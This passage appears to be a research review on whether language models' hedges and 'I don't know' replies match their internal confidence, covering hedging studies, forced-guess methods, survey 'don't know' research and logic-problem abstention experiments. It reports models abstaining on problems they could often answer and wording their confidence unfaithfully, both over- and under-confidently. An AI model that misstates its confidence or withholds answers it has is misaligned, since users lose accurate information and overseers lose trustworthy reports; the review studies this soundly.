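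For most of the models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was more informative than which hedge it contained. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between a model's rankings of the phrases on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. If the painter's model behaves like most of them, an archivist can learn something from whether it hedged but little from its choice of "perhaps" over "probably".

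### Reasoning models

Reasoning models' chains of thought often contain expressions of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the individual steps of these chains instead of the final replies. For each step they tested, they sampled ten new continuations from the text before it and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

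Across five datasets, QwQ-32B had an average decisiveness of 0.63 and an average agreement of 0.76, so its wording was less confident than the agreement among its samples suggested. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, showed the opposite pattern, with a decisiveness of 0.72 and an agreement of 0.68.

Gani and colleagues also compared two chat models with versions of them that other researchers had trained on two million reasoning traces. The figures below are for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Token confidence here is a score computed from the model's token probabilities.

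| Model | Decisiveness before and after | Token confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

In Llama, the training added expressions of doubt while token confidence rose slightly. In Qwen, token confidence fell, but much less than decisiveness did. These results are some of the most direct evidence that training can make a model sound more doubtful without making it correspondingly less confident.

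The comparison is a limited test of premise 3 because it did not use resampling and its result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token confidence but only 0.10 with agreement among samples. Hesitation in a chain of thought may also be part of working out the answer, as when a model stops to check a calculation, and the final reply may omit it.

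Gani and colleagues report overall faithfulness scores of about 0.64 to 0.78, but these are not comparable with the earlier scores because their version of cMFG averages only over the range of confidence that the model uses. If that range ran from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that never hedged would score 0.8. The prompts that had worked best in MetaFaith made almost no difference to the average score. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper on metacognition reports no new faithfulness scores, but it cites earlier findings that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models. Gani and colleagues' results give little support for that view, at least for the wording inside chains of thought.

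### Unnecessary and missing hedging

None of these studies reports how much of the mismatch is unnecessary hedging and how much is missing hedging. On ordinary prompts, though, the models in the 2024 study never hedged unless told to, and Liu and colleagues often found an average decisiveness near 1.0. Fully decisive wording cannot understate a model's confidence, so it is fairly clear that nearly all of the mismatch on these prompts was missing hedging.

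When the prompt asks for expressions of uncertainty, both kinds appear. A rough split is possible for the two reasoning models. Let U be the average amount by which confidence exceeds decisiveness, counting zero where it doesn't, and let M be the same average in the other direction. Then

U − M = mean confidence − mean decisiveness
U + M = 1 − mean faithfulness

For QwQ-32B, U − M is 0.13. Its resampling-based faithfulness score is 0.67, so U + M is about 0.33. Solving the two equations gives U = 0.23 and M = 0.10, so unnecessary hedging (U) makes up about 70% of the mismatch. The same calculation gives about 45% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Both percentages are approximate because the published score weights confidence levels differently from a simple mean. They also describe reasoning steps rather than replies to a user.

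Liu and Cohan provide indirect evidence about chat models. For each phrase, they measured the gap between how decisive it sounds to human readers and how confident the model is when using it. The gaps were larger for phrases used with more confidence. They did not report whether the phrases sounded more or less decisive than the model's confidence warranted. But decisiveness cannot exceed 1, so if a model's average confidence when using a phrase is 0.9, the phrase can sound too decisive by at most 0.1 on average, and any gap beyond that must come from unnecessary hedging. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use such phrases automatically, whatever their uncertainty.

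Premise 3 therefore poorly describes how models reply by default, since they more often sound too sure. It is more plausible for models that a prompt or further training has pushed towards expressing doubt.

### Replies that name no answer

A reply of "I don't know" can't be scored for faithfulness because, unlike "Perhaps 1931", it contains no claim to compare with the samples. Yona and colleagues dropped such replies in the 2024 study, where they made up 1% of replies to the plain prompt, 10% of replies to the instruction to hedge and 8% when that instruction came with examples. Liu and colleagues also excluded them from MetaFaith, where they were at most 5% of replies in any setting. These scores therefore can't be used to assess the 14 abstentions in the painter example.

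The main results of the two 2026 studies do not separate plain abstentions from other expressions of doubt. Liu and Cohan score sentences, and Gani and colleagues score reasoning steps. Including "I don't know" in such a calculation could also be misleading, because a rule that counts contradictions would score it as a claim the model was very confident in.

The excluded replies may be few, but they express the most doubt, so they can understate a belief the most. Suppose that 90% of a model's replies name an answer and have a mean faithfulness of 0.70. The rest are abstentions, which a researcher scores as having zero decisiveness for the model's favourite answer. If the model's guesses agree 85% of the time on the questions where it abstained, the abstentions score 0.15 each and lower the overall mean to about 0.65. If the guesses agree only 15% of the time, the abstentions score 0.85 each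 and raise the mean to about 0.72. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to force the model to answer the questions where it abstained.

The measured confidence also depends on how abstentions among the samples are scored. MetaFaith counts a sample that neither supports nor conflicts with a claim as half consistent. If the judge put the 14 abstentions on the painter question in that category, the model's confidence in 1931 would be 0.60, compared with 0.95 if only contradictions counted against it. For the same samples, "I'm not sure, perhaps 1931" would then understate the model's confidence by 0.20 under the first rule and by 0.55 under the second.

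### Whether hedged answers are more often wrong

A hedge could still warn readers about errors even when it doesn't reflect how consistently the model answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open-weight models hedged without being asked to. They used 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". They asked the models only for accurate and concise answers, and two raters coded the replies' wording and correctness.

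Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. After allowing for differences in question difficulty and model strength, the odds of a hedge were still about 2.5 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

The signal was weak, though, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In most pairs of a wrong and a right answer, neither is hedged, and these ties count as half, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. If each answer is treated as simply hedged or unhedged, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, or about 0.57, close to the published figure.

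Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the overall error rate only from about 44% to 40%, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. It would also have removed about 11% of the correct answers. Leaving out the details raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that the models hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

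The coding may understate how informative the wording was, since the raters put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement. Sadi and colleagues also excluded refusals and requests for clarification that offered no answer, so their results concern hedges like "perhaps 1931", not "I don't know". They planned to repeat questions to test the models' consistency but did not, so their data cannot show whether the 36% of hedged answers that were right were the ones the models would have repeated.

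Other confidence signals do better than unprompted hedges. Yona and colleagues (2026) put the usual AUROC for such signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, a model that withheld its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would lose 52% of its correct answers if the signal's AUROC was 0.71, and about 28% if it was 0.85. They argue that the model should instead give its uncertain answers with suitable hedges, so that the user still gets the correct ones.

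One way to make hedges more informative is to set them by calculation. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system in which a language model first writes short notes of facts it recalls about a question. It does this once without random sampling and five times with it. A small trained network estimates the probability p that each note is true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The system then passes the note to a language model that writes the answer, with a verbal hedge that expresses a confidence c:

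c / (1 − c) = [p / (1 − p)] × (U / λ)

In this formula, U is the reward for a true note and λ is the penalty for a false one. Pham and Tran set U/λ to 2 for notes that help answer the question and 0.25 for notes that are true but peripheral.

Under these settings, a note with an 85% chance of being true gets a confidence of 92% if it is useful and 59% if it is peripheral. The 59% hedge understates the system's estimate by design. A reader would need to know the rewards to reverse the formula and recover the 85%.

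## What a forced guess measures

A researcher has to force a guess to find out whether a model that says "I don't know" still favours an answer. Premise 1 requires the guess to come from the state that produced the hedge, but it may not, because every way of forcing a guess changes the text that the model responds to. A forced guess can also be right by luck, and repeated guesses can agree for reasons unrelated to the particular question.

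### Ways to force an answer

Researchers can force a guess on a multiple-choice question by deleting the "Unknown" option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic problems in which a model reads premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. Deleting "Unknown" also gives the model a hint, because a list with only "True" and "False" implies that the premises settle the answer. When Ling and colleagues asked three models to explain their abstentions, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the problem being unanswerable, not to their own inability. If those explanations were accurate, the shorter list contradicted the models' reason for abstaining, and their guesses may partly reflect that hint.

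Open questions have no "don't know" option to remove, so the usual way to force an answer is to ask for a best guess. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used this instruction in surveys of scientific knowledge and offered no "don't know" option. It warns that estimates of public knowledge may depend on how strongly a survey encourages guessing. Asking for a best guess lowers the standard from a true answer to a plausible one. A model with no information about a particular painter can meet the lower standard by naming a typical birth year for painters, so the question now partly tests knowledge of painters in general.

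A researcher can also tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. If the model abstained only because its confidence was below its answering threshold, it should now give the answer it already favoured. This method is therefore the closest to premise 1, provided that the model's replies respond to stated penalties at all. However, the instruction removes the reason to abstain without forbidding it, so some replies may still be "I don't know".

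In the last method, the researcher writes the start of the reply, such as "I am not sure but it could be", and lets the model continue. This keeps the doubt in the text while prompting an answer. However, the researcher wrote that doubt, and the model might never have expressed it. A closer test would add "but if I had to name a year, it would be" to replies in which the model itself wrote "I don't know".

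A researcher can force the guess in a new conversation or as a follow-up to the hedge. The forced guesses about the painter came from new conversations, so no hedge preceded them. A follow-up ties each guess to a particular "I don't know", but the model then computes its guess from text that includes that reply, which might make its guesses more varied. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters.

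### Answers that follow an expression of doubt

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tested prepared openings on text-davinci-003, an old GPT-3 model. They used 997 search queries and 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining several facts. They first collected one answer per question without random sampling and checked whether it was right. They then asked each question again with one of four openings, two doubtful and two certain, and annotators judged whether the new answer was at least partly consistent with the original.

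| Opening (HotpotQA) | Consistent when the original was right | Consistent when the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It must be" | 82.8% | 32.9% |
| "Undoubtedly it is" | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it is" | 86.1% | 46.3% |

Joo and colleagues found no clear difference in how often the model kept its answer after a doubtful opening and after a certain one. We would expect this if hedging words have little effect on which answer the model prefers.

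Compared with the plain prompt, though, all four openings made a large difference. Only 34.5% of the original HotpotQA answers were right, so the figures in the table imply that about 40% of all answers changed after "I am not sure but it could be". Most of the wrong answers to questions about numbers changed, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use this method on birth years. Still, right answers changed less often than wrong ones. The same figures imply that about half of the answers that stayed the same after the doubtful opening were right, compared with 11% of the original answers that changed.

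The model also sometimes kept its answer while becoming less sure of it. Among the HotpotQA answers that stayed consistent, the average probability per token fell by about 18% after "I am not sure but it could be" and 9% after "It must be". Joo and colleagues suggest that a doubtful opening spreads probability over other answers but leaves the original one most likely. They also drew ten samples per question to estimate entropy, which rose from 0.28 without an opening to 0.46 after "I am not sure but it could be" and 0.42 after "It must be". Answer concentration measured after a prepared opening therefore depends partly on the opening.

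The model rarely abstained under the plain prompt, so the experiment did not test guesses after an abstention. The model sometimes abstained even after openings that expressed certainty. One reply continued "It must be" with "impossible to answer this question without more information", so supplying the opening words does not guarantee a guess.

### The correction for lucky guesses

Some forced guesses will be right by chance. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share a of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Its accuracy when forced to answer is

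P = a + (1 − a)g

Solving for the share it knows gives

a = (P − g) / (1 − g)

If all the options are equally likely to be right, g is 1/2 with two options, so the formula simplifies to a = 2P − 1, and 1/4 with four options, so it simplifies to a = (4P − 1)/3.

| Accuracy when forced (P) | Share known, two options | Share known, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 66% | 32% | 55% |
| 85% | 70% | 80% |

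When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and reran the problems on which their models had abstained, accuracy averaged about 66%. With two options left, this corresponds to knowing 32% of the answers and guessing at random on the rest.

The estimate of *a*, the share known, is also less precise than the accuracy it comes from. If the 66% accuracy came from 100 questions, the 95% interval would be about 57% to 75% for accuracy and about 13% to 51% for the share known. *Measurement Gap*, a paper on how surveys measure knowledge, cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which about half of the questions offered only two choices. The paper warns that this format dramatically inflates estimates of what the public knows.

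The correction needs an answer key because P is an accuracy. An archivist could therefore apply it only to painters with documented dates. It also gives only a share of the whole set of questions and cannot identify which guesses were lucky.

A more basic problem is the assumption that the model either knows an answer completely or has no idea. A model with a 66% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly would also have an accuracy of 66%, although it fully knew none of the answers. Mondak (1999), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, raised this problem for surveys, suggesting that knowledge may not be discrete and that counting correct answers is therefore imprecise. Partial knowledge also changes the success rate of guesses. If a model can rule out two of the four options on each question but has to guess between the other two, it will be right half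 the time, and the formula with g = 1/4 will count it as knowing a third of the answers.

Firm but false beliefs are missing from the formula too. If a share b of the questions have answers that the model confidently gets wrong, then

P = a + (1 − a − b)g

If a model answers 66% of two-option questions correctly (P) and is confidently wrong on 20% (b), it knows the answer to 52%. The standard correction gives 32%, because it counts the confident errors as unlucky guesses and subtracts an equal number of correct answers as lucky ones.

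Open questions have no list of options from which to calculate g. The chance of guessing a painter's birth year might be 1 in 100 for a model choosing among a century of years, or 1 in 10 if the painter's name and style narrow the range. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response options and the measurement of political knowledge*, note that people seem to know more when questions are closed than when they are open. Some of that difference could come from lucky guesses, but some could also come from the options helping people remember the answer.

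One way to estimate g is to ask twice. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* describes a statistical model of people who take the same test on two occasions. If nobody forgets anything between the tests, anyone who is right the first time and wrong the second must have guessed the first answer. In that model

g = (right, then wrong) / (right, then wrong + wrong both times)

Suppose a language model makes two separate forced guesses for each of 1,000 painters with known dates. It is wrong both times for 567 painters, right and then wrong for 63, wrong and then right for 63, and right both times for 307. The formula gives g = 63/630, or 10%. Accuracy on each round is 37%, so the share known is (0.37 − 0.10)/0.90, or 30%. The method assumes that when the model doesn't know the answer, its two guesses are independent. If it repeats the same guess instead, a lucky answer will be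 right twice and count as knowledge.

### Default answers

High agreement does not require high accuracy. A model with no information about any painter in the archive might say "1930" whenever someone insists on a birth year. Its answer concentration would be 100% for every painter, but its accuracy would be the share of them born in 1930, perhaps 2%. A default is an answer like this, which a model gives because of the type of question and not because of anything it has learned about the particular case. Other defaults could include a common surname for an unknown author or a round year for an undated event. The models that almost always named the Sahara when asked for a desert showed how strong such preferences can be, although "Sahara" was a correct answer to that question.

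Defaults can also be accurate. If 70% of the painters in an archive were American, a model that always answered "American" would be right 70% of the time without recognising any of the names. The sensible value of g is then 0.7, the success rate of the default. A model that was right 76% of the time would know (0.76 − 0.70)/0.30, or 20%, of the nationalities. Setting g near zero because the world has many countries would raise that estimate to about 76%.

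The same difficulty affects true-or-false questions. Ling and colleagues' full sets contained equal numbers of true and false conclusions, but the problems a model abstained on may not have been balanced. If 66% of those conclusions were false, a model that always answered "False" when forced would be right 66% of the time, with perfect agreement, without knowing any of the answers.

Guesses can disagree even when the model has some information about the answer. If its guesses for the birth year of a painter born in 1931 are split evenly between 1931 and 1932, its answer concentration is only 50%, but it has narrowed the birth year to two candidates.

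1931 is not a round year, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the 17 matching guesses for the painter. The model might still tend to guess 1931 for any painter whose name suggests that generation.

### Invented people as a control

A researcher can look for defaults by asking about people who never existed. For the archive, the researcher would invent perhaps 100 painters whose names match the real ones in language and period, and check that no real painter shares a name with them. The researcher would then force 20 guesses for each, using the same prompt and sampling settings as for the real painters. The model cannot have learned birth years for invented painters, so any agreement among its guesses has to come from the wording of the question or from hints in the names.

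Let f be the share of real painters whose guesses reach some level of agreement, such as 85%, and d the share of invented painters whose guesses do. Suppose the model has specific information about a share k of the real painters and treats the others like invented ones. Defaults then produce high agreement for a share (1 − k)d of the real painters. As a fraction of all the real painters with high agreement, that is

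(1 − k)d / f ≤ d / f

If 40% of the real painters and 10% of the invented ones reach 85% agreement, default answers can account for at most a quarter of the high-agreement cases among the real painters. If 35% of the invented painters reach it, default answers could account for up to seven eighths. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, unlike the correction for lucky guesses.

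If the model also guesses "1931" most often for many of the invented painters, the 17 matching guesses are weak evidence that it has learned anything about the real painter. If its guesses for the invented painters cluster around other years, "1931" is less likely to be just a default answer.

The invented names should carry the same hints as the real ones, because a Polish name or one fashionable in the 1920s makes some birth years more plausible than others. If they lack those hints, the control will underestimate how often defaults produce agreement. The model might also respond differently to names it treats as made up, for instance by replying that no such painter exists. Also asking for the birth year of "a minor painter", without a name, would show the default for the question itself.

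Even a well-matched control can only show that the model has specific information. That information may be false, as when the model has mixed up two painters with similar names.

Questions about events after a model's training are close to this control, because the model cannot have read the answers. But some of the high agreement that Ye and colleagues found on such questions may come from sensible forecasting, and a model cannot forecast the birth year of an invented painter.

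Survey researchers have long asked people about issues that do not exist. *Fictitious issues revisited* concludes that people who offer an opinion work out what the question probably means and answer in light of their party loyalties and current political debate, rather than by a "mental coin flip". Their answers can therefore follow a pattern even though they could not have known anything about the issue.

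### Pressing people who say "don't know"

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether "don't know" answers conceal knowledge. Pew Research Center (2010) describes the worry that surveys offering "don't know" could seriously understate what the public knows, because people who are fairly sure of an answer might choose "don't know" instead. Mondak argued that personality affects who guesses and who admits ignorance, so two people with the same knowledge can get different scores. He recommended closed questions that do not explicitly offer "don't know".

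Sturgis, Allum and Smith tested this argument in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007). They asked people who chose "don't know" for a best guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people who answered "don't know" had little partial knowledge, and urged caution about Mondak's recommendation. Their design links each guess to a particular "don't know", as a follow-up prompt would for a model.

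Forced guesses can score at chance level even when a few of the people guessing know the answer. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of the people who know a fact mark "don't know" on a closed question. Suppose 500 people in a survey know a fact, and 15 of them choose "don't know". Another 185 people choose it because they don't know the fact. If these 200 people were forced to pick from four options, they would be right about 31% of the time instead of 25%. A study of that size would miss the difference about half the time.

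Luskin and Bullock used random assignment in a study published in 2011, whose title begins *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*. They found no evidence that people in live interviews were hiding knowledge behind the option. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment on three online platforms, encouraging some people to guess and others to say "don't know". Two of the platforms gave the same result as the live interviews. The third was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The regression tables in the *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, which cover about 2,600 people, give these effects of encouraging guesses:

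| Platform | Change in "don't know" replies per person | Change in correct answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |

On Mechanical Turk, about nine in ten of the "don't know" replies that the instruction eliminated became correct answers, assuming it changed no other replies. The margins of error are wide, but there was almost no gain on the other two platforms. Brown and Pope attribute this difference to attention checks and other quality controls, which had taught Mechanical Turk workers to avoid mistakes. By analogy, whether a model's "I don't know" hides an answer may depend on how its training treated errors, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

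Researchers still dispute the role of personality in "don't know" replies. Mondak found that these replies and wrong answers differ in statistical analyses, and he took this as a sign that the usual measures of knowledge were flawed. Jessee (2015) concluded that "don't know" indicates even less knowledge than a wrong answer, whether people score high or low on each of five common personality measures. Jessee's evidence suggests that "don't know" is a fairly reliable sign of ignorance in most people.

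"Don't know" replies may also indicate how confident the people who did answer were. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 survey questions and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who gave an answer. If something similar held across a model's samples, the 14 abstentions about the painter would be a reason to trust the five replies of "1931" less. That would need separate testing, since the survey result compares groups of people and the replies about the painter all come from one model.

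### When people say they are guessing

Psychologists who study unconscious knowledge use a related test, the guessing criterion. In a typical experiment, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They then judge whether new strings follow the same rules and say whether each judgement was a guess. If the judgements they called guesses are right more often than chance, the researcher infers that people have knowledge they are unaware of.

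Suppose people call 200 of their yes-or-no judgements guesses, and 120 of these are right. With g = 1/2, the correction gives a = 20%. Critics object that people may say "guess" when they have a weak hunch they are aware of. Someone who uses the word for any confidence below 70% could be right 60% of the time without any unconscious knowledge. The same objection applies when a model says "I don't know" and then answers accurately when forced to. Its accuracy shows that it had some useful information, but not that it meant "I don't know" as a claim to have none.

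## Experiments that compare abstaining with answering

Researchers have run similar tests on language models by letting a model abstain, then making it answer the same questions and checking how often the withheld answers are right. They were right from about 11% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, the kind of question and the wording of the prompt.

### An "Unknown" option on logic problems

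Ling and colleagues took 500 problems each from FLD, which contains synthetic proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO, which contains premises that people wrote in ordinary English. Three models reasoned through each problem and gave a verdict, first with only "True" and "False" as options and then with "Unknown" added.

| Model and collection | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstentions |
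|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

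The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the abstention rate never changed by more than 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models abstain because there is an extra option, whatever its label.

Their prompts suggest a simpler explanation. When they added the third option to the FLD problems, they also changed the question from whether the conclusion was true or false to whether it was "true, false, or undetermined", and they kept that wording in the random-word prompts. A model therefore had three possible verdicts and three labels, and "Cerulean" was the only label left for "undetermined". The four-option prompts gained an "Unknown" option but no hint that a question might lack an answer, so the two kinds of question also differed in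 their instructions.

The wording also affects what an abstention means. In these logic problems, "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, and it is the correct answer to some other problems in both collections. A model that wrongly answers "Unknown" has made a mistake about the problem and does not necessarily have a hidden preference for "True" or "False".

Ling and colleagues interpret the models' claims that these problems were unanswerable as a failure of introspection, since the models could often answer when forced. But the only other explanation the models could choose was that the problem had been too difficult and they had given up. The explanation they chose restates what "undetermined" means.

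One of the paper's own examples fits this reading. A FOLIO problem asks whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The conclusion is false because the premises imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone. GPT-5.4-nano missed this step, reasoned that nothing forced Jack to be a phone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues judge that the reasoning had already reached "False" and that the model abandoned it at the last moment. But the model's faulty reasoning supported "Uncertain", because it showed only that the conclusion didn't follow, not that it was false.

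### How many withheld answers the models knew

Ling and colleagues continued each conversation in which a model had chosen "Unknown". They told the model to pay more attention, assured it that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", and required it to answer "True" or "False". The models were right 66.1% of the time on average, and between 52.5% and 83.4% of the time across the six combinations of model and collection. The known share of 32% calculated earlier is based on this average and ranges from 5% to 67% across the combinations.

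The correction makes no allowance for partial knowledge, so the 32% is not a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that concealed knowledge, although Ling and colleagues call it one. They also stress that once "Unknown" was no longer an option, the models correctly answered most of the problems they had abstained on, but random guessing would get half of them right.

They consider GPT-5.4-nano on FLD the clearest case. It abstained on 69.4% of the problems, although it had answered 61.9% correctly when it couldn't abstain, and they argue that genuine uncertainty can't explain this. But when it was forced to answer the problems it had abstained on, its accuracy was 52.5%, which is statistically no better than chance. GPT-5.4-nano therefore seems to have had good reason to abstain on these problems, which make up about a third of all the abstentions in the study.

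The table allows another estimate of forced accuracy, from a prompt that contained neither a previous "Unknown" nor an assurance that the problem was solvable. Suppose that adding "Unknown" did not change a model's accuracy on the problems it still answered. The whole loss of accuracy then comes from problems that the model had answered correctly before and now abstained on. Dividing the loss by the abstention rate gives the original accuracy on those problems:

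19.8 / 34.5 = 57%

The result is between 55% and 60% for all six combinations. An accuracy of 57% corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers, half the published figure. The follow-up message may therefore have helped the model, either through its hint or by allowing a second attempt at the proof. However, the 57% depends on the assumption. If the models became one percentage point more accurate on the problems they still answered, the estimate would rise by about two points.

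On either estimate, the models abstained mostly on problems they found hard. When they could choose "Unknown" but chose "True" or "False", about 91% of those answers were correct. They chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems that the facts left open and 34.5% of the answerable ones.

Ling and colleagues checked whether the models' written reasoning pointed to an answer even when they abstained, using a classifier to judge which verdict each text supported. In those cases, 40.6% of the texts supported the correct verdict and 37.4% supported the opposite one. They acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance, so the texts are not evidence that the models had worked out the answers.

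Ling and colleagues also used a logit lens, which converts the activity in each layer of a model into provisional token probabilities. In three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, allowing the answer "UNKNOWN" raised its probability mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. They describe this as a late override of a correct answer. But any model that follows instructions should make "UNKNOWN" more probable once it is allowed, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether earlier layers favoured the correct verdict.

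Another reason for caution is that the three commercial models ran on a partner company's computers and, according to a note in the paper, performed very differently from the public versions.

### Repeated abstentions and the effect of training

Ling and colleagues repeated the three-option prompt three times for every problem on which a model had abstained. The model chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of these problems, which matches the forced accuracy by coincidence. If each reply had been an independent draw at the model's overall abstention rate, the expected share would have been 8.2%.

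This rules out random noise as the explanation for the abstentions, but not uncertainty, because the 8.2% holds only if a model is equally likely to abstain on every problem. A model that is unsure about hard problems should keep abstaining on the same ones, and models did abstain more often on proofs with more steps (rank correlation 0.32). But difficulty was not the only influence, since abstention could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps.

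The sampling temperature had little effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 points.

Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of the open model Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the two smallest models, tuning increased both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for every point of accuracy gained. In the two largest models, tuning made almost no difference to abstention, partly because larger untuned models already abstained more. A small tuned model may therefore answer "Unknown" more often than its untuned version even though it solves more problems.

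### Confidence measured before the abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured language models' confidence before offering them any way to abstain. They took 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and had a language model write three wrong options for each. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered with a single number and were not asked to reason first.

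In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. Their confidence was the probability they gave to the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The rescaling required known answers, so the measure is not label-free. In the second phase, the models could choose "5" to abstain. The researchers warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

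GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence helped predict which ones. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstention by about 12 percentage points. On a standardised scale, the effect of confidence was 0.99, around ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or features of the question's wording. Confidence still left much of the behaviour unexplained. A statistical model based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over using the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

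Kumaran and colleagues used these fits to infer an answering threshold for each model, defined here as the confidence at which it abstains half the time. The threshold was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. For GPT-4o they report 77%, which matches the fit with all the predictors. The coefficients of the fit with confidence alone give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. Even with a threshold of 56%, GPT-4o would often abstain when it gave one option a probability above 50%.

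We can also use the published results to estimate how often each model's forced answers were correct on the questions it later abstained on. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second phase, it answered 30.0% of them correctly and abstained on 56.6%. If its accuracy on the questions it still answered did not change, its forced accuracy on the questions it abstained on was (63.7 − 30.0) / 56.6, or about 60%.

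| Model | Abstentions | Accuracy when it answered | Estimated forced accuracy on abstained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 71% | 59% |

The DeepSeek result doesn't depend much on the assumption. Even if DeepSeek had been right in the first phase on every question it went on to answer, it would still have been right on at least 61% of the questions it abstained on. (For Gemma and Qwen, the accuracies in the third column come from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's own figures of 60.5% and 73.1% don't match those shares.)

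When forced to answer the questions they had abstained on, the models were only 7 to 13 points less accurate than on the questions they chose to answer. By this estimate, their abstentions poorly predicted which answers would have been wrong.

The number of answers the models knew is harder to estimate because it depends on how often their guesses succeed. One of the wrong options was meant to be unrelated to the question. A question about who won an engineering award, for example, included the option "Golden Gate", which a model could easily rule out. The correction for lucky guesses implies that GPT-4o knew 46% of the answers it withheld if its guesses succeed one time in four, but only 19% if they succeed half the time.

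These abstention rates also bear on the logic experiments. Ling and colleagues found almost no abstention on four-option questions, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found rates of 27% to 82%, so the number of options can't be what prevents abstention. A prompt that recommends caution and says a question may have no correct answer seems to matter much more than the presence of another option.

### Changing abstention from inside the model

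Confidence and abstention could be correlated because both depend on something else. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. For Gemma, the pattern was the difference in average activity between two groups of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. In one group, its best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and in the other the difference was small.

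They then asked Gemma 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

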